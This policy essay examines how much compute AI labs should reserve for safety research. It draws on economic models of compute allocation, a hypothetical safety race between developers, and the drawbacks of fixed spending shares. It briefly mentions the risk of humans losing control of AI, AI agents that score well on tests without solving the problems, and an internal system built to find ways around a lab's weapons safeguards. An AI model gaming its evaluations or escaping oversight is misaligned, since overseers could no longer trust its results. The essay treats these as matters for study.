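IFP, a Washington policy institute, proposes a conditional rule. The government would identify the kinds of automated AI research that could pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. A company that crossed a threshold would face incentives to move compute and staff to either making further automation safer or bringing AI to more users. When the danger is low, this wastes less compute than a reserve set aside in advance. However, it requires the company to move resources just when it has most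 to gain from continuing its research. A company with an existing reserve only has to leave it alone. Under IFP's rule, the company could also meet its obligation by serving more customers instead of working on safety.

### Taking compute from customers or from research

A company that gives alignment researchers more chips has fewer for other work. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the Texas A&M University economist Gan (2026) models where those chips should come from. The model has a single lab that starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. At that split, the lab takes 18 months to go from an AI that can automate coding to one that outperforms the top human experts.

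In this model, a catastrophe means that people permanently lose control of AI. Part of the risk builds up each month that a dangerous AI model is in use, and part comes from each increase in capability, however slowly it happens. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later risk. A regulator tries to minimise the total risk without reducing customers' service too much or delaying any advance by more than 12 months. The 12-month limit represents the threat from a rival.

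Taking compute from capability research slows research progress, while taking it from customers does not. Slower progress gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but it also means more months of exposure at each level of danger. It also delays when the lab can finish its capability research and give the chips used for it to customers.

Which choice does less harm depends on how much compute customers would get on that day. If the lab can switch all its research chips to serving customers, their share jumps from 45% to 95%. Each month of delay then harms them a lot, so it is better to take compute from them now. If the research chips can't serve customers, their share stays at 45%, a delay does them little harm, and capability research should give up compute as well. In Gan's main scenario, the better choice changes when the customers' later share is 63.5%, which he calls the funding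 threshold. He finds support for both possibilities in Anthropic's prospectus, which calls the company's compute fungible but also warns that the company may end up with infrastructure poorly suited to its needs.

The best source of safety compute also depends on how the lab's compute is initially split. Gan finds that when capability research starts with more than about 64% of the compute, the lab loses less by taking safety compute from that research than from customers, even if customers could use every chip the research releases. He notes that in one leading lab's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of compute spending was for uses other than serving paying customers. Based on those accounts, the lab should take safety compute from capability research, even though Gan's main scenario favours taking it from customers.

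In that scenario, the regulator lets customers lose about 2.1 months' worth of the services they would otherwise have received. Giving the compute behind those services to safety research, with more of it early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% at full speed to 51%. Slowing capability research as well would lower it by less than one percentage point. If the chance at full speed is 25% instead, it falls to 14%.

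These results follow from a set of assumptions, and Gan describes them as a scenario built from judgements about risk. He chose the 75% as a starting point rather than estimating it. The fall depends on how quickly compute turns into safety knowledge, which nobody has measured. The model does give a reason to reserve compute early, since knowledge gained in the first month reduces the risk in every later month.

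Gan also asks whether a regulator should wait to learn more about safety research before fixing its share. Among the constant shares he tested, committing early was only slightly worse than waiting, which is encouraging for anyone who wants a simple promise. The exception is when safety work also advances capabilities. That overlap, which also makes safety work hard to audit, makes it risky to commit to a share in advance.

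### The price of one third

Gan cites Bengio and co-authors (2024), who want at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. That is much larger than Anthropic's 6%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because budgets include salaries and ethical use is broader than safety.

Gan's equations give a rough idea of what one third would cost in time. He assumes that the speed of capability research rises with the square root of the compute it uses, so halving the compute cuts the speed by about 29%. He also assumes that total compute doubles every six months, which doubles its square root every 12. If capability research keeps a constant x% of the compute, the number of months it needs, T, follows from

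2^(T/12) − 1 = 1.83 × √(50/x)

where 1.83 is the value of the left side at 18 months. The table applies this to three splits, in all of which customers keep 45%.

| Safety research, share of all compute | Capability research, share of all compute | Safety's share of research compute | Months to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 9% | 18.0 |
| 10% | 45% | 18% | 18.6 |
| 18.3% | 36.7% | 33% | 19.8 |

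Raising safety's share of research compute to a third delays the lab by less than two months, because total compute grows fast enough to soon make up for the smaller share left for other research. Even if that research slowed in proportion to the compute it lost, the delay would be about 2.4 months.

To a government, two months may seem a bargain, but an executive may see them as most of the company's lead over its rivals.

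### What a rival does to the choice

Bueno de Mesquita and co-authors (2026) study this conflict. In their model, as Gan describes it, either firms in a race choose once how to divide their resources between speed and safety, or a planner chooses for them. A hypothetical race shows why the firms and the planner might choose differently.

Two AI developers compete for a $100 billion prize, which the winner collects only if its AI is safe. Each can reserve 5% or 20% of its compute for safety. The winner's AI has an 80% chance of being safe with the smaller reserve and a 90% chance with the larger one. If both reserve the same amount, each has a 50% chance of winning. If one reserves less than the other, its chance rises to 60%. The table shows the first developer's expected winnings.

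| First developer's reserve | Rival reserves 20% | Rival reserves 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $45 billion | $36 billion |
| 5% | $48 billion | $40 billion |

The first developer earns more by choosing the smaller reserve, whatever the rival does. The rival is in the same position, so both choose 5% and expect $40 billion each. A rule that made both reserve 20% would raise this to $45 billion each and cut the chance of a disaster from 20% to 10%. Each developer might therefore vote for a shared minimum even though it wouldn't reserve that much on its own.

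The rule has to be enforced, because either developer could gain $3 billion by secretly breaking it. If auditors catch only one breach in four, the penalty must exceed $12 billion to make cheating unprofitable on average. A third developer in a country without the rule could also win the race with a 5% reserve, and the rule would then have slowed its two more careful competitors.

A shared minimum isn't always necessary. If the smaller reserve gave only a 60% chance of safety, each developer would earn more by reserving 20%, whatever its rival did. An executive who believes that neglecting alignment will probably ruin her own company would fund it without a law. The case for a minimum is strongest when the danger is too small to persuade a developer to reserve more but large enough to matter to everyone else, especially since the developers' payoffs exclude the harm a disaster would do to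 other people.

### The case against a fixed share

A minimum share gives a company a reason to pad its safety budget. It can count the compute its classifiers use, test each model on ten times as many questions as it needs, or run a small experiment on its largest model. If a team learns to run the same test with half the chips, it has to find another use for the rest, or the company falls below its minimum. The legal spending minimums at Equifax and T-Mobile had the same weakness, but an executive can waste compute faster than money, because a job that uses thousands of chips takes only a few minutes to start.

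Good researchers may also be scarcer than chips. Suppose a company has 200 alignment researchers, each of whom can usefully run $50,000 of experiments a week, for a total of $10 million. If a rule reserves $17 million of compute a week for them, the other $7 million will go to weak projects or sit idle while customers wait.

AI agents weaken that objection. The project that cost $18,000 took very little human time once people had chosen the problem. If agents let each researcher run three times as many useful experiments, the same 200 people could use $30 million of compute a week, and a reserve of $17 million would be too small. But people still have to choose good problems and notice when an agent has found a way to score well without solving them.

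A company can reduce the waste by lending out reserved chips when its alignment researchers aren't using them. A product team, for example, could run jobs that stop when the researchers need the chips back. The company would then have to report how much compute the researchers asked for and how quickly they got it, as well as how much they used. Otherwise managers could discourage requests and present the low usage as evidence that the researchers didn't need more.

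Promising results instead of inputs would avoid rewarding waste. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a goal, set in February 2026, of building an internal system to find ways around the company's safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. By January 2027, the system was to do at least as well as all the outsiders in Anthropic's reward programme for finding such weaknesses. Anthropic reported that it had met the goal in October 2026. It didn't need to specify how many chips the work would take, and a more efficient method would have helped it meet the goal.

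Anthropic chose that goal and judged for itself whether it had succeeded. Outsiders had also been testing the same safeguards, which gave it an obvious comparison. Research on aligning AI systems that don't yet exist has no such comparison. A company can't sensibly promise a discovery by a set date, but it can promise researchers the computing power to look for one.
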